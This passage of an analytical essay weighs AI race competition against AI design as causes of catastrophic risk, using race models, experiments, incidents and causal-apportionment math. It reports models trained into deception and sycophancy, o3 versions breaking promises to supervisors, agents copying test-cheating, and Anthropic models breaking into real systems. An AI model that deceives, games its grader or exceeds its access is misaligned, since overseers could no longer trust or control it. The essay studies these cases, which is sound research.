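|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 50 points |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 10 points |

The teams behave identically in all three rows, but competition accounts for all of the risk in the first row and only a small part of it in the last. An analyst therefore cannot determine how much risk competition adds from companies' behavior alone, and also needs an estimate of the residual risk.

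In Gan's model, the risk that competition adds depends on the technology in a more complicated way. If safety research were twice as productive, the risk would be 44% in a race and 3.5% under the common rule, so competition would add about 40 points instead of 69. If it were three quarters as productive, competition would add about 82 points. But if safety research achieved nothing, the companies would have no reason to slow down even under a common rule, so competition would add nothing. Competition adds the most risk in this model when more time for safety research would help a lot and racing companies have too little of it.

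The shape of the rule linking precautions to risk matters as well as its level. In the 2013 model, risk falls steadily as precautions increase. Polborn's model has a hidden threshold, and in Tan's the chance of safety rises quickly at first and then levels off. Nobody has enough data on advanced AI to choose among these, and experts can be badly wrong about a new technology even when they understand the physics. Polborn cites a hydrogen bomb test that released two and a half times the energy its designers had calculated, because they had treated one of the isotopes in the fuel as nearly inert.

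## What experiments and incidents show about each cause

Race models have to assume how precautions affect risk. Experiments on real AI systems can replace some of these assumptions with measurements, though only for harms much smaller than a catastrophe. What an experiment shows about a cause depends on what the researchers varied and what they held fixed. If they changed only the training, the result is evidence about design, even if the training imitated a market. Incidents are harder to interpret because nobody controlled the conditions, so an investigator has to work out what would have happened under different ones. In both cases, it helps to ask whether a developer without rivals would have encountered the same behaviour.

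### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a language model to win customers, voters or readers makes it less honest. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. In the sales task, the model wrote alternative pitches for the same product, and 20 customers simulated by another AI model chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch most customers preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

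A third AI model then checked the messages for false claims. The table gives the results for text feedback.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
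| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The abstract makes these changes sound larger. It reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, which is a rise from about 17 false posts to 49 in every 1,024. It also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different versions of the training. The version that increased sales by 6.3% increased deceptive marketing by 5.7%.

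False claims became more common in five of the six rows, but Llama's social media posts became more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading even though they won hardly any more customers, so greater success does not fully explain the increase in deception. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric still increased, but on average election disinformation did not. The simulated customers seem to have judged persuasion realistically, since real people comparing product descriptions preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%).

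El and Zou varied the training and held the starting models, products and instructions fixed, so their results are evidence about a training method that rewards approval. They describe the results as the effect of market competition, but they never varied the competition. The audience always chose between two messages, so the experiment can't show whether a model would be more honest without a rival. The evidence about training is also incomplete, because they did not train a comparison group on randomly chosen messages, which would have shown how much of the change came from extra training of any kind.

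A monopolist might well use the same method, since it also earns more by persuading people to buy, but a candidate without an opponent would have much less reason to. The link between competition and this kind of training is plausible, and may be stronger in politics than in sales, but it is an assumption of the experiment rather than a result.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI trained a model on real users' approval for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after it started releasing it.

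Developers usually combine several reward signals in training, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI's GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

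The checks before release failed too. The update did well on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no release test for it, and it decided that the users' approval outweighed the testers' doubts. The user trial was a poor check for flattery because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up would do well in it.

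By this account, both the training method and commercial incentives seem to have contributed. Without the new signal, the model would probably have flattered people less, and if OpenAI had listened to its testers, most users would never have used the faulty version. User approval, which has obvious commercial value, influenced both the training and the decision to release the model.

Evidence that competition was responsible is much weaker. Neither account mentions a rival or a deadline, though a company explaining its own mistake has little reason to volunteer that it was in a hurry. A monopolist could have made the same mistake, although it might have found it easier to wait. OpenAI's later promise to test for sycophancy before each release, and to let such problems block a launch, is more informative. It had the same rivals after the incident as before, so if it could take these precautions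 in May, it could probably have taken them in April. Competition may still have made it less attentive.

### Training models to please the grader

A model that has learned to please its automated grader is hard to distinguish from one that does what its developers intend, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

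Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one long training run, which aimed only to make the model more capable and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. They taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and taught the other the reverse. They used documents because a capable model might have disbelieved the same claims in its instructions or recognized a test.

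Each copy then received a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It could keep the promise or break it to complete the task. The table shows how often the copies broke their promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

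Further training made o3 much less honest when it thought the grader rewarded finishing the task, and more honest when it thought the grader rewarded honesty. Whether the training made o3 more dishonest therefore depends on what o3 believed about the grader. In one case, a version from late in this training described its plan as "explicit deception" in its written reasoning, then carried it out.

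Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless habits, such as whether the model puts text in single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European law. When the documents described conflicts among those other authorities instead, the model's preferences changed comparatively little. This is evidence against the idea that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents. But the trend was clear in only two of the four main coding tests and mixed in the other two.

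They also examined models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. This training raised the grader's influence over one coding habit from 33 percentage points to 86 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The researchers varied the amount of training and the model's beliefs, while the developer and its market stayed the same, so the results are evidence about design. A developer without rivals that trained a model the same way for the same length of time would probably get the same behaviour. But it might choose to stop sooner or add more safety training, so competition could still affect the outcome. The o3 versions in the experiment had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the product that OpenAI released.

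### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour while working on a task, without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests, and told the agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid kept these instructions the same and changed what the agents could see. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

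Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% did when a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work. Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the code cheated. The record may have encouraged agents to cheat both by suggesting that cheating was permitted and by showing them how to do it.

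In one experiment, permission alone greatly increased cheating. Of 68 agents that could not see anyone else's work, 30 cheated after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 that did not read this.

Warnings worked well if they came before the system accepted a cheat. When one teammate had cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 agents cheated too. The number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after a second. A company could therefore reduce cheating by changing how its agents work together, without retraining them or slowing the industry.

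The agents were teammates rather than competitors, and nothing in the experiments changed any company's commercial position. A monopolist using the same model in the same kind of team would see the same cheating. Vaid's comparison of models is another reason not to blame the race alone. With one accepted cheat in the record, gpt-5.6-luna cheated 96% of the time, up from 44%. GPT-4.1 reached 86%, up from 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra reached 58%, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 encountered an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

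Anthropic and OpenAI compete in the same market, so competition alone can't explain why one company's model cheated and the other's did not. Vaid thinks alignment training may be part of the explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate it because the models also differ in size and training data. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and one kind of task, and cites another experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

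### Claude's actions on real systems

Developers have also seen unwanted behaviour outside controlled experiments. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models, including Mythos 5, had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

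Anthropic later judged that the models' actions were misaligned but narrow in scope. The models kept working on the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they had done. One innocent explanation was that Claude thought it was in a simulation. To test this, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but attacked anyway. Anthropic changed only the evidence given to the model, so this small experiment suggests that clearer labels alone would not have stopped it.

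According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company also ran automated monitors over the records of its recent internal tests of unreleased models. In the tests that used its sandbox, software that isolates a model from other systems, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach something forbidden. Models had used gaps that people left when they set up the sandbox incorrectly, but none of these led to a break-in outside it. Anthropic also built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

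A developer without rivals would probably see the same tendency to press on in its models if it trained them the same way. It could also leave a test environment connected by mistake, though a hurried company may make that mistake more often. To attribute the break-ins to competition, an investigator would need evidence of hurry, such as a shortened testing schedule or a skipped check of the test environment. Anthropic's classifier shows that at least one further precaution was possible even in a race.

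### Asking experts to rate both causes

No experiment can measure the probability of a catastrophe, so some researchers ask experts to estimate it. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. After each round of this Delphi study, the experts saw one another's anonymized ratings and reasons and could change their own answers.

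The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert estimated the severity of only those they knew about. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or human rights, within five years. The experts considered one future in which companies and governments carried on as before, and another in which they took practical, affordable precautions.

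| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Chance of catastrophe with current practices | Chance with practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals | 125 | About 17% | 9% |

The survey's categories for competition and misaligned design overlap, so its results don't show that the two are about equally to blame. The survey defined competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers more likely to release "unsafe and error-prone systems". If a company released a misaligned system too early to beat a rival, and the system caused a catastrophe, it would fit both categories.

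The other ratings also show that these figures aren't shares of a total. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under current practices, and the other six at least 5% each, so the 24 figures add up to more than 200%. Saeri and colleagues warn that the catastrophes are likely to be correlated, and report that experts said racing enables the most severe risks.

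*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) avoids this problem by treating competitive pressure as an amplifier that makes other risks, such as misalignment, more likely and more severe, rather than as a separate risk to rate beside them. Instead of rating competition and misalignment side by side, an expert could estimate the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI twice, once with the present race and once without it.

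The effect of precautions is also hard to interpret. The estimate for competition fell by more than half and the one for misalignment by slightly less than half, but this may not mean that competition is easier to reduce. Saeri and colleagues did not specify the precautions, so each expert may have imagined different ones. The two estimates also came from different groups of experts, and people may worry most about the subject they study. The uncertainty is large compared with the differences in the table, since the 95% confidence interval for competition with current practices runs from 12% to about 22%.

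### An experiment that varies both causes

A study that varies only economic incentives or only AI design can't show how to divide responsibility between them, because the effect it measures may depend on the other cause. Researchers have to vary both in the same experiment to find out whether it does. The simplest design has four groups, which combine two levels of competitive pressure with two training methods.

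Suppose researchers have 400 small teams each train the same model to answer complaints for an online shop. They pair half of the teams as rivals and pay only the first in each pair to finish. They pay each of the remaining teams for a finished system, even if another team is faster. Within each half, they randomly assign 100 teams to method A, which rewards answers that customers like, and 100 to method B, which also checks the answers against the facts. All teams get the same computing power and final deadline. Assessors who don't know which team built which system then count the systems that lie to customers. The results might look like these invented figures.

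| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | 10% | 4% |
| High pressure | 30% | 6% |

Pressure adds 20 percentage points to the rate of lying under method A but only 2 under method B. Replacing method A with method B removes 24 points under high pressure but only 6 under low pressure. Pressure therefore does most of its harm in combination with method A, and the interaction is 18 points, the difference between 20 and 2. The researchers needed all four groups to see this, because testing pressure with only one method would have led them to conclude that its effect was either 20 points or 2.

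Interactions are hard to measure precisely. Even with 100 teams in each group, the margin of error on the 18 points would be about 12 points in either direction, and halving it would take four times as many teams. The experiment also assigns each team its method, so it misses the harm pressure might do by leading hurried teams to choose method A. The researchers could add teams that choose their own method, to see how often pressure changes the choice.

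An experiment that varies both competitive pressure and training method could start with El and Zou's simulated market, which would be inexpensive to use. In the low-pressure condition, each customer could see a single pitch and decide whether to buy. The second training method could reward accuracy as well as sales. This would test how pressure affects a model, but not how it affects the developers who decide when to stop testing one. AI agents could play the developers inexpensively, although they might not respond to a rival as a company would. Even if the experiment worked perfectly, it would only measure lies to customers, and the two causes might combine differently in a catastrophe.

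Of the studies above, the one by Højmark and colleagues comes closest to this design. They tested an early and a late version of o3, each under two beliefs about the grader. The effect of the belief was 16 points in the early version and 78 points in the late one, an interaction of 62 points. But the incentive was the model's belief about its own reward, not a company's fear of losing to a rival, and the two versions differed in the amount of training, not the method. To study competition this way, researchers would have to vary what developers stood to gain by finishing first.

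## Dividing a risk between two interacting causes

Suppose researchers somehow knew the probability of a catastrophe with both a race and a dangerous design, with each alone, and with neither. They could calculate how strongly the two causes interact, but they would still need a rule for dividing the risk between them. The available rules give the same division when the effects of the causes simply add together, but can give very different ones when they don't.

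### Forces, bricks and mortar

Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, first published in 1988, considers a particle that accelerates under both gravity and electricity. Newton's law gives the gravitational force, Coulomb's law gives the electrical force, and dividing each force by the particle's mass gives the acceleration it produces. If gravity produces 6 metres per second squared and electricity produces 4 in the same direction, the total is 10. Gravity would still produce 6 if the electricity were switched off, so the amount gravity contributes is the same as the difference it makes to the total.

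We can't say that a man who is 180 cm tall owes 100 cm to his genes and 80 cm to his food, because he needs both to have any height at all. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Lewontin (2006) compared two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one makes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the amounts of mortar and brick. Lewontin concluded that nobody can assign quantities to the causes of a single event unless the causes are completely independent.

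Gravity and electricity have additive effects on the particle, meaning that each has the same effect whatever the level of the other. Competition and AI design are probably not additive, and in this they resemble the bricks and mortar in the wall. If an opaque system is dangerous mainly because a hurried developer releases it too early, the effect of its design depends on how much competition the developer faces.

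### Why comparing companies doesn't help

Scientists who can't divide a height between its causes often use analysis of variance to divide the differences in height instead. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (Northcott, 2006) explained the technique with the example of a farmer who grows three strains of corn with three fertilizers. The table gives the invented average heights in centimetres.

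| Strain | SuperGro | FastGro | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | 145 | 115 | 85 |
| Normal | 140 | 110 | 80 |
| Cheap | 135 | 105 | 75 |

The overall average is 110 cm. The averages for the three strains are 115, 110 and 105, and those for the three fertilizers are 140, 110 and 80. For each factor, the analyst squares each average's distance from 110, adds up the squares and multiplies the sum by three, because each average covers three groups of plants. The result is 150 for strain and 5,400 for fertilizer, so fertilizer accounts for about 97% of the variation.

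That percentage depends on which plants the farmer grew. If she had used SuperGro everywhere, the heights would have been 145, 140 and 135, and strain would have accounted for all of the variation, even though fertilizer affected the plants as much as before. Lewontin warned that a cause can account for little variation either because it has little effect or because it hardly varies across the population, and analysis of variance can't distinguish the two.

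This is a serious problem for AI because every leading developer is racing, so comparing them cannot show the effect of racing. In the invented experiment described earlier, teams under high pressure built systems that lied 30% of the time with method A and 6% with method B. If five companies were all under high pressure, two using method A and three using method B, the training method would account for all of the differences between them. Yet relieving the pressure would reduce the rate of lying under method A from 30% to 10%.

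Lewontin objected to a similar mistake about heritability, the proportion of the variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences. Some people took a high heritability as evidence that a better environment would achieve little. Lewontin replied that a trait can have a heritability of 100% and still change completely after a simple change in the environment, which is why doctors can treat inborn errors of metabolism. Similarly, a common speed limit might make every AI company safer even if design explained all the present differences in their safety records.

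Removing one source of variation can increase the variation that remains. In the invented experiment, the rates of lying were 10%, 4%, 30% and 6%, which have a variance of about 107. If all the teams had been under high pressure, pressure would no longer have varied between them, but the variance in lying would have risen to 144.

Sesardic (2022), in *Heritability and Causality*, considers such objections greatly exaggerated for human behaviour. Even if he is right, people differ in both their genes and their environments, whereas the leading AI developers all have rivals, so there is no group without rivals to compare them with.

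### Measuring strength against an alternative

Sober concluded that different sciences apportion causal responsibility in different ways. Northcott disagreed and proposed one definition for all of them. He defined the strength of a cause as the size of the effect when the cause is present minus the size of the effect under a stated alternative, with everything else held as constant as possible.

For example, consider a single plant of the Expensive strain that grew to 145 cm with SuperGro. It would have had no height without any genes, or in interstellar space, so its genes and its environment each have a strength of 145 cm. But if we compare SuperGro with the average of the other two fertilizers, its strength is 45 cm, while the strength of the Expensive strain compared with the other two strains is only 7.5 cm. Whether genes and environment matter equally, or environment matters much more,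 therefore depends on which alternatives we compare them with.

Northcott also showed that analysis of variance can lead to bad decisions even when both causes vary. Suppose a farmer has an old greenhouse and an old strain of plant, and can afford to replace only one. The table gives the yield per plant.

| | Old greenhouse | New greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Old strain | 4 | 6 |
| New strain | 8 | 2 |

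The farmer should buy the new strain, which raises the yield from 4 to 8. But each strain has an average yield of 5, so strain has no importance in an analysis of variance. The averages for the greenhouses are 6 and 4, so the greenhouse counts as the stronger cause in this analysis. The mistake comes from including the yield of 2, which the farmer could get only by buying both.

By Northcott's definition, a legislator who can change only the amount of competition should compare the risk with and without a race while keeping the technology fixed. This gives a useful number, but the strengths of two causes need not add up to the total effect. In the example of genes and environment, each cause has a strength of 145 cm, and so do the two together. Northcott saw no paradox, because the calculation never gives a strength greater than the total effect, even for both causes together.

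*Interactionism, Post-interactionism, and Causal Complexity* (Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez, 2021) likewise argued that a complicated mixture of causes doesn't prevent us from comparing their contributions. Lewontin's objection is strongest against anyone who claims to have discovered a natural division. An analyst who openly chooses a rule can still produce percentages, though they will depend partly on that rule.

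### What would disappear without each cause

Epidemiologists often use the attributable fraction, the proportion of a risk that would disappear if one cause were removed and the others stayed. It is Northcott's measure expressed as a proportion of the whole risk. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses figures on lung cancer from a 1986 study in Telemark, Norway.

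| Exposure | Risk of lung cancer | Cases per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12% | 12 |
| Smoking only | 0.95% | 95 |
| Asbestos only | 0.67% | 67 |
| Both | 4.51% | 451 |

Among 10,000 smokers who worked with asbestos, 451 would develop lung cancer. If none of them had smoked, 67 would still have developed it, so smoking's attributable fraction is 384 out of 451, or 85%. If none had worked with asbestos, 95 would have developed it, so the fraction for asbestos is 356 out of 451, or 79%. The two fractions add up to 164%.

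The 451 cases consist of 12 background cases, 83 that smoking adds by itself, 55 that asbestos adds by itself, and 301 that occur only when people have both exposures. Removing either exposure would prevent those 301 cases, so both fractions include them.

Each fraction is correct, and a doctor advising asbestos workers to stop smoking needs the 85%. But we can't subtract it from 100% to conclude that asbestos is responsible for only 15%. Similarly, if ending the AI race would remove 90% of the risk, a better design might also remove 90%, so we can't conclude that design is responsible for only the other 10%.

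### Averaging over the orders

The Shapley value, which Critch suggested using, produces shares that add up to the total. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how members of a group could divide what they produce together. The analyst adds the causes one at a time, notes how much each one adds to the total, repeats this for every possible order, and averages the results for each cause. For the lung cancer cases, there are two orders.

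| Order | Cases added by smoking | Cases added by asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking first | 83 | 356 |
| Asbestos first | 384 | 55 |
| Average | 233.5 | 205.5 |

Dividing by 451 gives smoking 51.77% and asbestos 45.57%. The 12 background cases make up the other 2.66%.

When there are only two causes, a shortcut is to assign each cause what it would add by itself plus half of the joint effect. Smoking's share is 83 cases plus half of 301, which is 233.5. Sempere (2020), in *Shapley Values II*, describes the same calculation as two partners who each keep what they could have earned alone plus half of the gains from cooperating.

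The orders are steps in a calculation and don't represent which exposure a worker had first. Luo and colleagues describe a practice in online advertising that does depend on timing. Companies often credit a sale entirely to the last advertisement the customer clicked, even if one the customer saw earlier made them more likely to respond.

In favour of averaging, Sempere, in *Shapley values*, points out that it is the only rule with several attractive properties:

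- The shares add up to the total.
- Contributors that make the same difference in every combination get the same share.
- A contributor that never makes any difference gets nothing.
- If two separate results are added together, a contributor's share of the sum is the sum of its shares.

These properties suit a division of money, but it is less obvious that causation has to satisfy them. Someone who agrees with Lewontin could reject the requirement that the shares add up, because it assumes that the risk can be divided between its causes.

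### Sorting the cases by type

Luo and colleagues reach the same percentages in a different way. They start with a worker who had both exposures and developed cancer, and ask whether that worker would have developed it without one or both exposures. They then assign responsibility in each of the five cases that are possible if neither exposure ever prevents cancer.

| What would have given this worker cancer | Smoking's share | Asbestos's share | Possible number among 451 cases |
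|---|---|---|---|
| Only both exposures together | 50% | 50% | 301 to 356 |
| Smoking, with or without asbestos | 100% | 0% | 28 to 83 |
| Asbestos, with or without smoking | 0% | 100% | 0 to 55 |
| Either exposure | 50% | 50% | 0 to 55 |
| Neither exposure was needed | 0% | 0% | 12 |

Nobody can tell which type a particular worker belongs to, and the data give only ranges for the number of cases in most of the types, but this uncertainty doesn't affect the totals for smoking and asbestos. If one more case belongs to the "either exposure" type, then to match the data there must also be one more case in which both were necessary, and one fewer in each of the types with a single responsible cause. Smoking loses one full case and gains two halves, so its total is still 233.5. Asbestos does too, so its total is still 205.5.

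The method depends on several assumptions that would all be hard to meet for AI. It assumes no confounding, but developers' beliefs could lead to both rivalry and risky designs. It also assumes that neither cause ever prevents the harm, but competition may sometimes make AI safer by pushing companies to fix unreliable products. A third assumption is that the causes don't affect each other, although competition can influence how developers train their systems. Finally, the method assumes that responsibility should be split equally whenever both causes were necessary or either was enough.

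### A worked example for AI

No study provides the four risks for an AI catastrophe, but the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues can illustrate them. In that model, n is the number of teams, e is their enmity, and μ measures how much skill matters compared with haste. The risk is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

Suppose en is 1 under calm competition, as with two teams and an enmity of 0.5, and 5 under intense competition, as with five teams and an enmity of 1. Suppose also that μ is 4 for a forgiving technology and 1 for an unforgiving one, where cutting corners is much more useful for winning. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured enmity or μ for the real industry.

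| | Forgiving technology | Unforgiving technology |
|---|---|---|
| Calm competition | 0% | 0% |
| Intense competition | 20% | 80% |

Calming the competition would eliminate the 80% risk, while a forgiving technology would reduce it by 60 percentage points, to 20%. The attributable fractions are therefore 100% for incentives and 75% for technology. Someone who quoted only one of these figures could blame the risk entirely on competition or mostly on technology.

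The Shapley value averages what each cause adds to the risk when it comes first and when it comes second. Intense competition adds 20 points if it comes first and 80 if it comes second, an average of 50. The unforgiving technology adds 0 and 60, an average of 30. Incentives therefore get 62.5% of the 80 points and technology gets 37.5%.

Of 100 hypothetical worlds with intense competition and an unforgiving technology, 80 have a catastrophe. In 20 of those 80, intense competition would have been enough even with a forgiving technology, and in the other 60, both were necessary. If we attribute all of the 20 and half of the 60 to incentives, they account for 50 of the 80 catastrophes.

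So far, the example has used the model's assumption that full precautions remove all danger. To represent a view like that of Yudkowsky and Soares, suppose instead that the unforgiving technology has a residual technical risk of 90%, while the forgiving one still has none.

When competition is calm, the teams take full precautions and the risk is 90%. When it is intense, they choose a safety level of 0.2, which reduces the chance of success from 10% to 2% and so raises the risk to 98%.

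| | Forgiving technology | Unforgiving technology |
|---|---|---|
| Calm competition | 0% | 90% |
| Intense competition | 20% | 98% |

Competition now adds 20 points if we add it first and 8 if we add it second, an average of 14. The technology adds 90 points if we add it first and 78 if we add it second, an average of 84. We therefore attribute 14% of the risk to competition and 86% to the technology, although competition is as intense as before.

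The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of residual risk.

| Residual risk of the unforgiving technology | Total risk | Attributable fraction for incentives | Attributable fraction for technology | Shapley share of incentives | Shapley share of technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 100% | 75% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 20% | 84% | 76% | 76% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 95% | 21% | 79% | 21% | 79% |
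| 90% | 98% | 8% | 80% | 14% | 86% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% | 10% | 90% |

With these inputs, incentives get the larger share if the residual risk is below 20%, and technology does if it is above. Two people who agree about how AI companies behave could therefore name different main causes, because they disagree about what would happen to a careful developer.

At a residual risk of 75%, the effects are additive. Competition adds 20 percentage points with either technology, so the attributable fractions equal the Shapley shares. Below 75%, the causes reinforce each other and the fractions add up to more than 100%. Above 75%, the fractions add up to less than 100%, because some catastrophes would have happened with either cause alone.

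In the bottom row, the unforgiving technology always causes a catastrophe, so calming the competition removes none of the risk. Oddly, the Shapley value still gives incentives a 10% share, because intense competition would create a 20% risk with a forgiving technology. An analyst who cares only about what could change the actual outcome would want that share to be zero.

The shares also depend on which situation counts as calm. Suppose the technology again has no residual risk, but we compare the race among five teams with a contest between two teams that have an enmity of 1. Then en is 2, and the unforgiving technology already carries a 50% risk in the calmer situation. Competition's Shapley share falls from 62.5% to 31%.

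### Testing the equal split

The equal split of the joint effect is a convention, and measuring the four risks cannot show which split is correct. In the worked example, with no residual risk, incentives alone account for 20 of the 80 points, and incentives and technology jointly account for the other 60. The share of the risk assigned to incentives could therefore range from 25%, if all 60 joint points went to technology, to 100%, if they all went to incentives.

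The choice of rule matters much less if the residual risk is 90%. The share of incentives would then be between 8% and 20%, depending on how we treated the overlap between the causes. This range is entirely below the range of 25% to 100%, so changing the rule couldn't reverse the effect of the disagreement about residual risk, at least in this example.

Luo and colleagues defend the equal split as fair because it assigns responsibility only to active causes and treats them all alike. They consider other rules reasonable too, and applied three of them to the same lung cancer data. One assigns more responsibility to a worker's background vulnerability, another to smoking, and a third to asbestos, for cases in which an employer's negligence seems more blameworthy than a worker's smoking.

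| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 51.77% | 45.57% | 2.66% |
| More weight on background | 32.55% | 30.07% | 37.38% |
| More weight on smoking | 61–62% | 35–36% | 2.39% |
| More weight on the workplace | 40–41% | 56–57% | 2.39% |

The rules that favour smoking or the workplace give ranges because the uncertainty about the types no longer cancels out. The workplace rule also gives asbestos 20% of the responsibility even when smoking alone would have caused the cancer, because the employer created a dangerous environment. That may be a sensible way to set compensation, but the share then reflects blame as well as causation.

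Luo and colleagues then changed one figure, raising the invented risk from asbestos alone to 4%. Asbestos now got a larger share than smoking under all four rules, including 82% under the equal split. When one cause would do most of the harm alone, the joint effect is smaller, so there is less for the rules to divide differently.

Legal scholars have also used unequal shares. Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, argued that the properties behind the Shapley value match basic principles of the law on compensation for harm. They allowed weights, so one wrongdoer could bear more of the joint damage than another. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, connected these weights to an American legal guide that apportions damages first by causation and then by responsibility.

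In the AI example with no residual risk, giving incentives three times the weight of technology would assign them their own 20 points plus 45 of the 60 joint points, or 81% of the total. An analyst would have to justify the three-to-one ratio by something other than the four risks, such as how much each party was at fault.

Another objection to an equal split is that it ignores how replaceable each contributor is. Suppose an operation requires both a surgeon and a nurse. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. But the hospital could probably replace the nurse at short notice, while it might have to postpone the operation if the surgeon fell ill. Many people would therefore say the surgeon contributed more.

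The complaint is valid for a calculation that includes only one nurse. If we add a second nurse who could do the same job, the surgeon's share rises to two thirds and each nurse gets one sixth. Sempere gives a similar example of an organization with one vacancy and three equally good applicants, where the organization gets 75% of the credit and each applicant gets about 8%. The Shapley value can therefore account for replacements, but only if the analyst includes them in the calculation.

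Substitutes could greatly change how responsibility for an AI catastrophe is divided. Suppose a catastrophe requires both commercial competition and a dangerous training method, so each gets half of the responsibility. If developers who gave up that method would adopt another that was equally dangerous, competition would get two thirds and the two methods would share one third. If instead ambition or military rivalry would drive developers just as hard without commercial competition, the training method would get two thirds. An analyst therefore has to investigate what would replace each cause before calculating the shares.

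The shares can also depend on how finely we divide the causes. Suppose a catastrophe requires competition, a system with goals that nobody chose, and enough independence for the system to act on those goals. Design gets half of the responsibility if we count the system as one cause, but two thirds if we count its goals and its independence separately, because each of the three causes then gets a third. Sempere acknowledges that a party can sometimes gain by splitting itself up this way. An analyst can avoid the problem by first dividing the risk between competition and design, and then dividing design's share among its parts.

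People also disagree about whether Shapley shares should guide decisions. Sempere gives an example of two donors with $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project worth 15 units of benefit, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. If each donor counts the full 15 units as the result of their own gift, both will choose the joint project, even though the separate projects would produce 20 units in total. They will choose the separate projects if each counts a Shapley share of 7.5 units for the joint project.

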